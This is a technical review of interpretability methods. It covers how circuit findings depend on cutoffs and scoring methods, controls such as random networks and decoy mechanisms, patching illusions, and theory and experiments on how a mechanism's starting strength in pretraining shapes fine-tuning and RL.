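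In their broadest test, Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 connections:

- 464 appeared in at least one circuit.
- 231 appeared in at least 10% of circuits.
- 94 appeared in at least 30%.
- 7 appeared in over 80%, according to their summary. Their list of individual frequencies has only four above 80% and seven above 70%.

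The method is more consistent about which connections it leaves out than about which it includes. It left out the same 98.6% of connections under every setting, so it would be notable if one of them appeared after fine-tuning. Most of the other 464 are selected under some settings but not others, so their appearance after fine-tuning would be much less notable.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) studied the effect of the cutoff on circuits that consist of learned features instead of heads and describe a single prompt. With three settings, only 2.5% of the connections that appeared in any circuit appeared in all three, and 73% appeared in just one. Each stricter circuit lay inside the looser ones, so the 2.5% is the size of the strictest circuit (625 connections) relative to the loosest. The choice of setting could therefore make the circuit about forty times larger.

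Parekh also tried nine settings that were not nested, each strict in one respect and loose in another. In Gemma-2-2B, pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.33 on average. Replacing the activations of the parts found under every setting with those from another prompt moved the output towards that prompt's answer by 19.4, compared with 1.6 for an equal number of parts with similar estimated influence. But a connection's stability across settings only weakly predicted the effect of removing it (a correlation of 0.29), so a connection that survives every cutoff may still be unimportant.

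### A stable circuit may serve every task

A circuit can be stable because it contains components that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic, naming the recipient and multiple-choice science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of heads and MLPs. The task's circuit consisted of those that appeared in at least half of the examples. They then removed this circuit and compared the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLPs, drawn from the rest of the model:

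necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

Without the random set, a reader could mistake the general harm of removing a tenth of a model for evidence about the task. Li and Subramani found that necessity averaged about 0.56 when they scored components with a common form of edge attribution patching, and 0.11 when they used a newer method, relevance patching. Necessity was low for the logic task with both methods.

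They also compared the damage with that from removing another task's circuit, and repeated the tests with single neurons in place of whole heads and MLPs:

| | Heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 78–89% | 4–5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7–5.4 points | 26.8–29.4 points |

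The ranges cover the two scoring methods. Circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent across examples but not very task-specific. Removing the addition circuit, for example, harms an unrelated task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits of neurons are far more specific, but hardly any neurons recur across examples. The consistency of heads and MLPs also depends on the second cutoff. When a component had to appear in every example to count as part of the task's circuit, an average of 38.5% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit with edge attribution patching.

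Much of the overlap between tasks' circuits consists of MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Three of the four most frequently selected connections in GPT-2 small also start from MLPs. MLPs that appear in a circuit both before and after fine-tuning may therefore be parts that the model uses for any task.

This objection is weaker against the entity-tracking and sycophancy results. The entity-tracking circuit contains no MLPs, and the prompts with swapped answer letters separated the opinion heads from general answer-retrieval heads. The opinion heads also had similar effects on questions without answer letters, and eight of the top ten heads were the same.

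Li and Subramani found that the scoring method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while circuits that edge attribution patching found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one is therefore of little use unless the same method is used for both.

### Making conclusions less dependent on the cutoff

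The simplest improvement is to report the effect of every component before and after training, so that readers can apply their own cutoff. Chen and colleagues did this by plotting all the heads. They also calculated slopes from the plot, which, unlike the averages for the top ten heads, do not depend on how many heads one selects. *Navigating by Old Maps* also avoids a cutoff by summing the changes over all connections, though the total does not show which connections changed.

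Researchers who need a circuit with definite limits can vary the cutoff and show what changes. *LAWFUL* (2026) builds a series of circuits that recover from 30% to 90% of a model's performance, each containing the one before. Building such a series before and after fine-tuning would show whether a head that seems new enters at every level or only at one.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tries many cutoffs, compares the circuits on size, faithfulness and the damage from removing them, and has a person choose one cutoff for each model. This makes the choice more transparent, but a conclusion about training should also hold at the rejected cutoffs.

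Xu checked whether heads that stopped qualifying as induction heads had fallen only slightly below the cutoff. In OLMoE, the two most selective heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, so they would fail almost any cutoff. In Pythia, a head that had reached 164 fell only to about the cutoff. It clearly weakened, but whether it still counts as an induction head depends on where the cutoff is set.

To separate the effect of training from the effect of the sample, researchers can search for the circuit many times in each model and compare the overlap within a model with the overlap between models. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a cutoff for calling a circuit stable, an average overlap of at least 0.8 across at least 100 samples. In their resampling tests, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement reached it.

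Random sets of components are most useful when they match the circuit in everything except its supposed role. Prakash and colleagues matched the number of heads at each token position, and Li and Subramani matched the types of component. Comparing the circuit with another task's circuit is a harder test, because random components may do little, while another circuit contains components the model needs.

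The cue-following study combined several of these precautions. Gupta and colleagues ranked heads by how many switched answers each reversed, then tested the top eight together on other questions, although in Llama a fifth of the test cases had also been used to select the heads. The gap between these heads (at least 69%) and random sets (at most 8%) was so wide that the exact cutoff for a successful test makes little difference.

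Gupta and colleagues set many of their rules before running the tests. For example, they decided that exchanging attention patterns between two checkpoints would count as having no effect if it moved the behaviour by less than 30% of the difference between them. Another test looked at cases where a model withdrew a correct answer after the user challenged it. Patching the cue-following heads reversed 75% of these withdrawals in Gemma-2-2b and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%. They had set the threshold for success at 50% beforehand, so they reported the Llama result as a failure despite its large margin over random heads.

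A fine-tuning study could set a similar rule for "already present". It might require a head to have a larger effect in the base model than 95% of the other heads in the same layers, measured on questions not used to select the head. The 95% cutoff would still be arbitrary, but the researchers could no longer choose it to suit the result.

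## Could almost any circuit be found in a base model by looking hard enough?

A cutoff sets how large an effect must be to count as "already present", but it does not limit how hard researchers may search for one. A powerful enough search might find some version of almost any mechanism in almost any large network. If finding one were enough, every gain from fine-tuning would count as amplification, as would training a network from random weights, and the term would explain nothing.

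The claim that a base model already had a mechanism is still informative if the mechanism acts when the model runs normally, the search for it had limited power, and the same search fails in an untrained network of the same shape. Each condition guards against a kind of false positive that researchers have produced in experiments.

### Working subnetworks in random networks

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) searched a network with random weights for a part that could classify images. Their method gives every weight a score, keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer and sets the rest to zero. It then adjusts the scores, but never the weights, to reduce errors on training images.

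A subnetwork containing 30% of the weights in a network called Wide ResNet-50 classified 73.3% of images in the ImageNet benchmark correctly, the same share as a conventionally trained network with slightly more weights. Training all the weights of Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%.

A counting argument makes this less surprising. Let q be the tiny chance that any one subnetwork is good enough, and S the number of subnetworks. Then, roughly,

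chance that no subnetwork is good enough = (1 − q)^S

S grows so fast with the width of the network that this chance approaches zero.

Language tasks gave similar results. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built each layer of a translation model from a different subset of the same single layer of random weights. With pretrained embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), the model reached 92–98% of a trained transformer's score.

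Theorists call the general claim the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. Malach and others first proved it for simple networks in 2020, and Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended it to attention. Where a head attends depends on the product of its query and key matrices, so removing entries from two random matrices can approximate any product that training might have produced. For inputs of dimension d, H heads and an allowed error ε, each random head needs a width of the order of

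d × log(H × d^1.5 ÷ ε)

Attention heads in ordinary language models are many times narrower than their input, and the proof's extension to whole transformers leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that real models use. The proof therefore does not show that a typical base model contains every possible attention circuit.

The larger problem is what it means for a random network to "contain" the subnetwork. With all its weights in place, the random image classifier does no better than chance, so the subnetwork does nothing useful when the full network runs. Random weights hold no information about images, so any such information in the subnetwork must come from the selection, which Ramanujan and colleagues optimised over 100 passes through the training data. A choice of 30% of 69 million weights can hold about 61 million bits, so the search is itself a form of training.

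Circuit studies usually search with far less freedom. Picking the 72 heads of Llama-7B's entity-tracking circuit from 55,296 combinations of head and position requires only about 800 bits of information. Even so, Llama-7B did better on the box questions with only the heads on Goat's list active than with all its heads active. The extra accuracy appears only when other heads are switched off, so it shows what the base model's parts could do rather than how the model normally uses them.

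### Random layers with trained inputs and outputs

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, removed nothing from their random networks. They froze the attention heads and MLPs of small two-layer transformers at their random starting values, and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. The table compares these models with fully trained ones, where width is the length of each token's vector:

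| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Recalling the value that followed a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking that parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

On the recall task, the wide random model developed attention patterns like those of induction heads. Zhong and Andreas attribute the results to the network's size. In their explanation, a wide random network computes many different things in different subspaces of its activations, and training the embeddings maps the input into a subspace where the network happens to compute what the task requires.

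This works only for computations that need few dimensions. When Zhong and Andreas trained random models of width 512 to imitate small target transformers, the error rose sharply as the targets grew from 12 to 32 dimensions. Random models also memorised only 4.5% of a set of arbitrary associations, compared with 80.5% for fully trained models. At language modelling, random models of width 512 did about as well as fully trained models of width 32.

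The new input encoding is essential. When only the output layer was trained, accuracy on unseen modular additions was 0.4%. Pretraining has already fixed a base model's embeddings, so the model can't use a procedure on ordinary text if the procedure works only after someone re-encodes the input.

These results weaken one kind of evidence for reuse. Gupta and colleagues found that restoring the base model's weights in important heads hardly reduced cue-following. But Zhong and Andreas show that suitable inputs can make even random heads useful, so unchanged weights alone do not prove that the base model already had the mechanism. The stronger evidence is that the base model followed cues in plain text, with no change to its weights or activations.

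That example also shows why "normal running" has to include formats other than the one being tested. A mechanism that runs in plain text but is dormant in chat format meets the condition. A subnetwork that works only after researchers delete the rest of the network doesn't meet it.

### Patching that opens a new pathway

Researchers use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find which part of a component's activations carries a piece of information. DAS learns a direction in activation space such that copying the activation's value along that direction from one run to another changes the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this intervention can succeed by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use.

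Their simplest example is a network that returns its input x. It has three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is zero for every input, though the output would change if it weren't. Suppose the input is 3, and a researcher patches in the value from a run on 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This is exactly what the network outputs for an input of 5, although neither of the patched units contributes to the output when the network runs normally.

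Makelov and colleagues call the second unit "dormant" because patching in values from real inputs doesn't affect the output, although other values would. The cue-following mechanism is dormant in a different sense, since it does run on some real inputs. If fine-tuning trained an earlier component to write to a unit like the one Makelov and colleagues describe, a new signal would reach the output through an existing path.

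They found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who received an object. They used DAS to find a direction in the eighth MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the two names. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the entire MLP raised the preference by 8%. When they discarded the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. In a similar test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and further experiments supported that direction's role in the circuit.

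Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition. They attribute the observed cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives the objection some support because, as Makelov and colleagues note, rotating its hidden layer makes the supposedly illusory direction the one that carries the signal.

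More recent work offers a test that does not depend on deciding which direction is real. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. They prove that, for small changes,

effect of the whole state = effect of the learned part + effect of the rest

A part can therefore contribute more than the whole only if the rest contributes a negative amount. In GPT-2's MLP, for example, the rest would have to contribute roughly −55 points.

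In one common benchmark, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. A large learned effect is therefore weak evidence that a base model has a strong mechanism. But an excess does not prove that a direction is spurious, since GPT-2's residual-stream direction also exceeded the whole-state effect (140.7% against 123.6%).

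The head-level evidence for amplification largely avoids this problem, because Prakash and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (in the sycophancy study) and Gupta and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with outputs from real prompts, rather than learning new directions inside a head. The direction that Gupta and Gupta added to push a model towards the text is more vulnerable to it. They did not train the direction to produce the effect, but adding it could still move activations outside their usual range and work through a route the model rarely uses.

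### Matching a network to any algorithm

DAS belongs to a wider approach called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers choose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs agree. The share of cases in which they agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

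Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task if there is no limit on the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Roughly, if every input produces distinct activations, a flexible enough map can do the algorithm's work itself by recognising the input and moving the activations to a state that produces the required answer.

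The theorem assumes that the network already solves the task, so it does not apply to a base model that fails. In experiments, however, Sutter and colleagues tried to match Pythia models to a simple algorithm for naming the person who received an object. With a powerful non-linear map, the match reached 100% accuracy even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

In Pythia-410M, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, while the match from a more restricted, linear map improved roughly in step with the model's own performance. The linear result is more useful for a claim about a base model because a linear map could have failed to match the algorithm.

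Testing on new data also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test names was low, so the non-linear map had not captured a general procedure. This control detects a map that memorises its training examples, though not one that learns a general but false connection.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can make such false connections. Suppose one direction in a model distinguishes "man" from "woman", and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can join the two, so that patching from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes the verb to "are". It then looks as though the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, which no competent model of English does.

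This differs from the illusion in GPT-2 because the direction that controls the verb is active when the model runs normally, so looking only for unused pathways would miss it. The team found such false features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even with linear maps.

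Whole-state patching would reveal the problem in the gender example. Copying an entire layer from the run about a woman, at every position, reproduces that run's output, which is still "is". The check works less well when the learned feature produces the same answers as the model's real mechanism, because both patches then move the output in the same direction.

Researchers also disagree about how strictly to limit the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them unnecessarily restrictive. A stricter limit produces fewer false positives, but researchers can then miss a mechanism that the base model encodes in an unexpected way, and might wrongly conclude that training built it.

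### What an untrained network rules out

Applying the same search to a network with random weights shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and the search. Wang and colleagues made this comparison for their arithmetic circuits. They altered 10–90% of the questions, for example changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15 or 12 + 7 to 12 − 7, then traced each circuit again and measured robustness by how much the connections in the old and new circuits overlapped. On all five kinds of problem, circuits in the base and fine-tuned models were consistently more robust than those in a randomly initialised transformer. The base model answered only 46.9% of sums with numbers up to 100 correctly, compared with 96.8% for the fully fine-tuned model, so a circuit could be stable even in an inaccurate model.

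The comparison rules out that the tracing method returns equally stable circuits for any network of this shape, but it does not show that the base model's stable connections do arithmetic. The altered questions keep the same wording and layout, so connections that respond to digits, or to arithmetic prompts in general, would also be stable. The random network would help more if its circuits were also compared with the base model's on what they compute.

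Some measures hardly separate trained networks from random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features. Each feature is scored by how well a second language model can predict which texts activate it. The scores for trained and randomised models were much closer to each other than to those of a trained model given noise as input. A high score therefore cannot show that pretraining built the feature.

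A different search passes the control more convincingly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for 175 features in the individual dimensions of a model's activations. The same procedure found none of them in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but found 11 in a random Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between input embeddings, which persist even through random layers. An untrained network's score is therefore a baseline to subtract from the trained model's score.

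A base model can also beat this baseline fairly easily, because pretraining builds general machinery for reading text, which an untrained network lacks and which helps with almost any task. Comparing a circuit with random circuits from the same trained model instead tests whether any set of parts of that size would do. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test, for example of whether a circuit is more faithful than 90% of random ones. But a circuit of general-purpose parts could pass that test too.

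As a stricter control, researchers could search the base model for a mechanism that it should not have, such as one that uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". If the search finds this decoy as easily as the mechanism of interest, its success is weak evidence that the model has either one. Researchers could run the same test before and after fine-tuning, with the same limits on the search. A mechanism that is easier to find than the decoy in both models, and by a wider margin after fine-tuning, would be a much better candidate for amplification than one that researchers can find only by training a map to find it.

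## How does starting strength affect what training can do with a mechanism?

Whether fine-tuning can bring a base model's weak version of a mechanism to full strength depends on how weak it is at the start, how long training lasts and how much it helps with the task. Theorists have worked out exactly how these quantities are related in linear networks, which only multiply and add. Other researchers have varied the starting strength experimentally by controlling a small language model's pretraining data.

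### A mechanism as a product of two weights

In the invented "Nobel Peace" circuit, an attention head passes a signal to a neuron. Strong copying by the head achieves little if the neuron barely responds, and a responsive neuron achieves little if the head barely copies. The simplest way to model this is to treat the mechanism's strength, u, as the product of two weights:

u = a × b

If the fine-tuning task requires a strength of s, training reduces the loss

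loss = (s − ab)² ÷ 2

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much the change reduces the loss:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight therefore grows faster when the other is larger. The strength of the whole mechanism changes at the rate

du/dt = b × da/dt + a × db/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

If the two weights are equal, a² + b² equals 2u, which gives the growth equation:

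du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation and solved it. A mechanism that starts at strength u0 has, at time t, a strength of

u(t) = s × e^(2st) ÷ (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u0)

The time it takes to grow from u0 to a later strength uf is

t = (1 ÷ 2s) × ln[uf(s − u0) ÷ (u0(s − uf))]

The unit of time depends on the learning rate. With a target of s = 1, the formulas give:

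| Starting strength | Time to reach 0.9 | Strength after 3 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 5.7 | 0.04 |

In this model, the time a mechanism needs grows with the logarithm of its initial weakness, so one that starts 5,000 times weaker needs only about five times as long. Once a mechanism is weak, each further tenfold drop in starting strength adds about 1.15 units of time.

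Real training runs end after a set number of steps, so a modest difference in how long a mechanism takes to grow can decide the outcome. After 3 units of time, the mechanism that started at 0.01 reaches 80% of its target, while the one that started at 0.0001 reaches 4%. Someone who stopped there might conclude that fine-tuning cannot strengthen the weaker mechanism, although it would reach 90% after another 2.7 units.

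Growth from a weak start also looks sudden. The mechanism that starts at 0.0001 stays below 0.1 for the first 3.5 units, then climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in the next 2.2. Nothing special happens at 3.5 units. In proportion to its size, the mechanism grows fastest at the beginning, when it doubles about every 0.35 units. Researchers who count a mechanism as present only above 0.1 would see it appear between two checkpoints and might conclude that training had built a new mechanism. A logarithmic plot of strength would show steady growth from the start.

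The target strength, s, affects the speed of growth more than the starting strength does. If two mechanisms start at the same fraction of their targets, the one with s = 3 grows three times as fast as the one with s = 1. A mechanism that starts at 0.0003 with a target of 3 reaches 90% of its target in 1.9 units, sooner than one that starts at 0.1 with a target of 1. So the strongest mechanism in the base model isn't necessarily the one that fine-tuning strengthens most. A mechanism close to its target also has little left to gain, which may be why the heads that mattered most at the start did not gain more than the others in the experiment by Rojas Nunez and colleagues.

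If u is exactly zero and the weights are equal, both weights are zero. Neither then receives a gradient, so the mechanism never grows. Saxe and colleagues note that this fixed point is unstable, so even a tiny disturbance to both weights starts the growth.

### Zero effect does not always mean a slow start

The weights in real models are rarely equal. Saxe and colleagues show that the difference a² − b² stays constant throughout training. If c stands for this difference, the growth equation becomes

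du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) × (s − u)

When its two weights differ, a mechanism can grow from a strength of zero. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0, as if a head already copied "Nobel" forward but no neuron responded to it. The product is zero, so patching the head would have no effect on the output. But b receives a gradient immediately, and the mechanism reaches 0.9 in about 1.5 units of time, faster than an equal-weight mechanism with a starting strength of 0.1.

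LoRA begins the same way. One of its two small matrices usually starts with random values and the other with zeros, so together they have no effect at first, but training can still change them.

An auditor can only partly predict how a mechanism will respond to fine-tuning from its effect size in the base model. Patching measures roughly the product of the mechanism's weights, but how fast the mechanism grows also depends on the individual weights. Two mechanisms with no measurable effect may respond very differently to fine-tuning if one of them already has some of the necessary weights.

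Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, worked out the learning curves for whole layers of unequal weights. As the inequality increases, the S-shaped curve turns into one that rises fastest at the start:

u(t) ≈ s × (1 − e^(−|c|t)), starting from near zero

The long plateau disappears. The rate also no longer depends on s, so the network learns strong and weak associations at the same speed.

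The shape of a learning curve is also a poor guide to what training has done inside the network. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, Braun, Dominé and colleagues solved the equations for learning from a broad class of starting weights, including those learned on an earlier task. Small starting weights gave slow, step-like learning. Large ones gave fast, smooth learning, but when the two layers were balanced, the network ended up with the same internal representation as with small weights.

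Their solution also covers cases where old knowledge fits the new task badly. The network then has to weaken connections that link an input pattern to the wrong output pattern as well as strengthen the right ones, which a single value for starting strength can't capture.

### Longer chains make weakness expensive

Many circuits have more than two steps. The entity-tracking circuit in Llama-7B has four groups of heads, each of which depends on an earlier one. For a product of n equal weights, Saxe and colleagues give the equation

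du/dt = n × u^(2 − 2/n) × (s − u)

With four weights and a target of 1, the times to reach 0.9 from the four starting strengths in the table are about 0.6, 1.8, 5.3 and 50. Lowering the starting strength from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes training more than nine times as long, compared with 1.7 times for two weights. As the chain gets longer, training time gets closer to being inversely proportional to starting strength, so that halving the strength comes closer to doubling the time.

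A long chain can also make a mechanism look weaker than its parts. If each of four links has a strength of 0.1, their product is 0.0001. Measuring the links one by one with path patching could show that much more of the mechanism is in place than its effect on the output suggests.

Pretraining can provide the necessary head start, but only for tasks with a suitable structure. Saxe and colleagues pretrained a five-layer linear network to reproduce images of handwritten digits, then trained it to recognise them. The pretrained network learned faster than one that started from small random weights, even counting the time spent on pretraining. In their analysis, this works if the main patterns of variation in the inputs are also the ones that matter for the new task.

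These equations leave out several things that matter in a language model:

- **Competition:** the solutions assume that mechanisms grow independently. Saxe and colleagues found that competition between them delays learning.
- **Nonlinearity:** a nonlinear network that they simulated had similar learning curves, but they expected this to depend on the task.
- **Scarce data:** the loss contains the true target s, whereas a small set of fine-tuning examples may be compatible with many different solutions.
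- **Reinforcement learning:** the gradient points towards the target even when the mechanism is almost absent. RL has no such guide until the model happens to produce an answer that scores well.

### With few examples, starting strength affects what the model learns

When data are scarce, a strong mechanism has a further advantage. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied a network in which each feature's strength is the product of two weights, with separate pairs for positive and negative values. They pretrained the network, kept the first layer's weights, reset the second layer's, and fine-tuned it on a new task. If there are fewer examples than features, many combinations of features fit the data perfectly. Training settles on the one with the smallest penalty, and the penalty depends on the starting weights.

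In one extreme case, the penalty is

penalty = sum over all features of (fine-tuned strength)² ÷ |pretrained strength|

In one extreme case, the penalty for bringing a feature to a given strength is 100 times as large for a pretrained strength of 0.01 as for a pretrained strength of 1. The network will therefore fit the new data with strong old features wherever it can, even if a weak feature is the correct explanation. In another extreme case, the penalty is the sum of the fine-tuned strengths and does not depend on the pretrained strengths. Training then favors solutions with few features, whether those features are old or new.

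Anguita and colleagues prove that, whatever the starting weights, the more a network favours its pretrained features, the less it can favour solutions with few features. Between the two extremes, it can reuse pretrained features and still refine them. This is useful if pretraining learned the right features imperfectly, which is roughly the situation in amplification.

Anguita and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining data. With very little, the balance between the two layers hardly affected fine-tuning, because the pretrained signal was too weak to reuse. In the growth equation, by contrast, a weak signal only delays learning. The results differ because Anguita and colleagues measured errors on new data after training had finished, and extra training time cannot make up for missing examples.

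In an image classifier pretrained on 98 classes and fine-tuned on two more, smaller starting weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy on new images, as the theory predicts. But the experiment did not control how many features the two tasks shared.

### Learning a feature that pretraining did not provide

Fine-tuning can also build a new mechanism from a modest number of examples. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) proved this for a small nonlinear network in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. The correct answer depends on m + 1 features, each a direction in a d-dimensional input. Pretraining has provided m hidden units that detect m of the features perfectly. One spare unit has tiny weights that point in a random direction.

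With d = 500, a random direction typically overlaps with the missing feature by about 0.04, where 1 would mean the two directions are identical. The base network therefore contains material for a new detector but does not contain the detector itself, so if training produces one, that counts as construction.

"Two-timescale" means that the output weights learn much faster than the hidden weights. In the proof they learn infinitely faster, so the network always has the best possible output weights for its current hidden units. The process works as follows:

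1. The output weights adjust at once. The spare unit's output weight becomes large enough to compensate for its tiny hidden weights.
2. The large output weight gives the spare unit a large gradient. The speed at which a unit turns is proportional to 1 ÷ (length of its weights)², so the spare unit turns far faster than the pretrained ones.
3. The spare unit turns towards the missing feature while the pretrained units stay almost still. Their output weights, which had been compensating for the missing feature, return to their correct values.

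In the growth equation, a small mechanism grows slowly because both of its weights are small. Here, small hidden weights help because the output weight can become large.

The theorem states that, with high probability, the overlap between the spare unit and the missing feature is at least

1 − e^(−c(t − Cm)) for any time t ≥ Cm

where c and C are constants. Learning starts slowly, with a delay proportional to m, and the remaining error then shrinks exponentially. The number of examples required is proportional to d and does not depend on m, whereas learning all the features from scratch takes at least on the order of m × d examples.

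The proof needs strong assumptions. The features must be at right angles and of equal length, the inputs must be random Gaussian vectors, and the labels must be noise-free. The input dimension d must be at least a constant multiple of m², because otherwise the spare unit may start in a bad direction and settle on a wrong solution. Only one feature can be missing, and the spare unit must start close to zero but not at it.

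In an experiment with m = 20, d = 500 and 4,000 examples, Boursier and Flammarion dropped the requirement of right angles and equal lengths. Training both layers at the same speed fitted the examples almost perfectly but distorted the pretrained features. Two-timescale training preserved those features and did much better on new data, though it needed more passes through the examples. Training only the output weights could not learn the missing feature.

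The result shows that fine-tuning can sometimes build an absent mechanism, but the missing piece here is small, a single detector whose output feeds directly into the answer. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning could build a circuit with several missing steps as easily.

### Varying how often pretraining shows a skill

Researchers can control a mechanism's starting strength by pretraining small models on data they choose, which is hard to do with an existing language model. In 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues used artificial tasks to pretrain models with capabilities of varying strength, then fine-tuned those models. Fine-tuning usually left a capability in place and added a thin "wrapper" that changed how the model used it. A little further training could bring the original capability back.

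Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled both pretraining and RL in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They generated arithmetic word problems whose number of operations and setting could vary independently, so the same calculation might be about animals in zoos or schools in different cities.

One study pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Nearly all the problems in the pretraining data were about zoos and had 2 to 20 operations. The rest were about schools, had only two operations, and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data, depending on the model. Every model then received the same RL training on about 200,000 problems, half about zoos and half about schools, with 2 to 20 operations.

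Zhang and colleagues tested the models on school problems using pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 sampled answers is correct. An answer counted only if every intermediate step was also right. RL failed to extend the longer calculations to school problems when these made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. It succeeded when they made up 1%, even on problems with 20 operations.

Further experiments show that 1% is not a general threshold:

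| School problems in pretraining | Operations in those problems | School problems in RL | Performance on school problems after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1% | 2 | 50% | Transfer fails |
| 1% or 10% | 2 | 50% | Transfer succeeds |
| 1% | 2 | 0% or 1% | Very little transfer |
| 1% | 2 | 10% | Pass@128 rises by more than 76 points |
| 0.1% | 2 to 20 | 0% | Substantial transfer |

In the last row, 0.1% was enough because pretraining had included school problems of every length. The model then did well on these problems even though RL included none. The content of the examples therefore matters as well as their number. The third and fourth rows show that a model with a sufficient start can still fail to improve if RL rarely exercises the skill.

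The sharp change between 0.1% and 1% exposure seems to conflict with the growth equation. If starting strength were proportional to exposure, a tenfold reduction in exposure would lengthen training by only about 1.15 units of time. The fixed length of the RL runs and the long chains of operations could each explain part of the discrepancy. But the rewards of the models with 0% and 0.1% exposure did not improve during RL, which suggests that these models produced too few correct answers for RL to reinforce.

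Zhang and colleagues did not examine the models' circuits, so exposure is only a stand-in for the strength of a mechanism. We cannot tell whether 0.1% exposure left a very weak mechanism for school problems or none. They also tested no exposure levels between 0.1% and 1%, so the exact threshold is unknown.

### The largest gains come from a partial start

A stronger start does not always bring a larger gain. In the growth equation with s = 1, one unit of training adds 0.06 to a mechanism that starts at 0.01, 0.35 to one at 0.1, 0.38 to one at 0.5, and 0.09 to one at 0.9.

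Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the share of harder problems, with up to ten operations, in pretraining and then gave every model the same RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations. RL helped most when the harder problems made up about 20% of pretraining, raising pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any the model had seen in either stage. When pretraining included more of the harder problems, final scores were higher but RL added less.

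The difficulty of the RL problems mattered in the same way. For a model pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 on problems longer than those in pretraining. When RL used problems with 17 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved, the reward stagnated.

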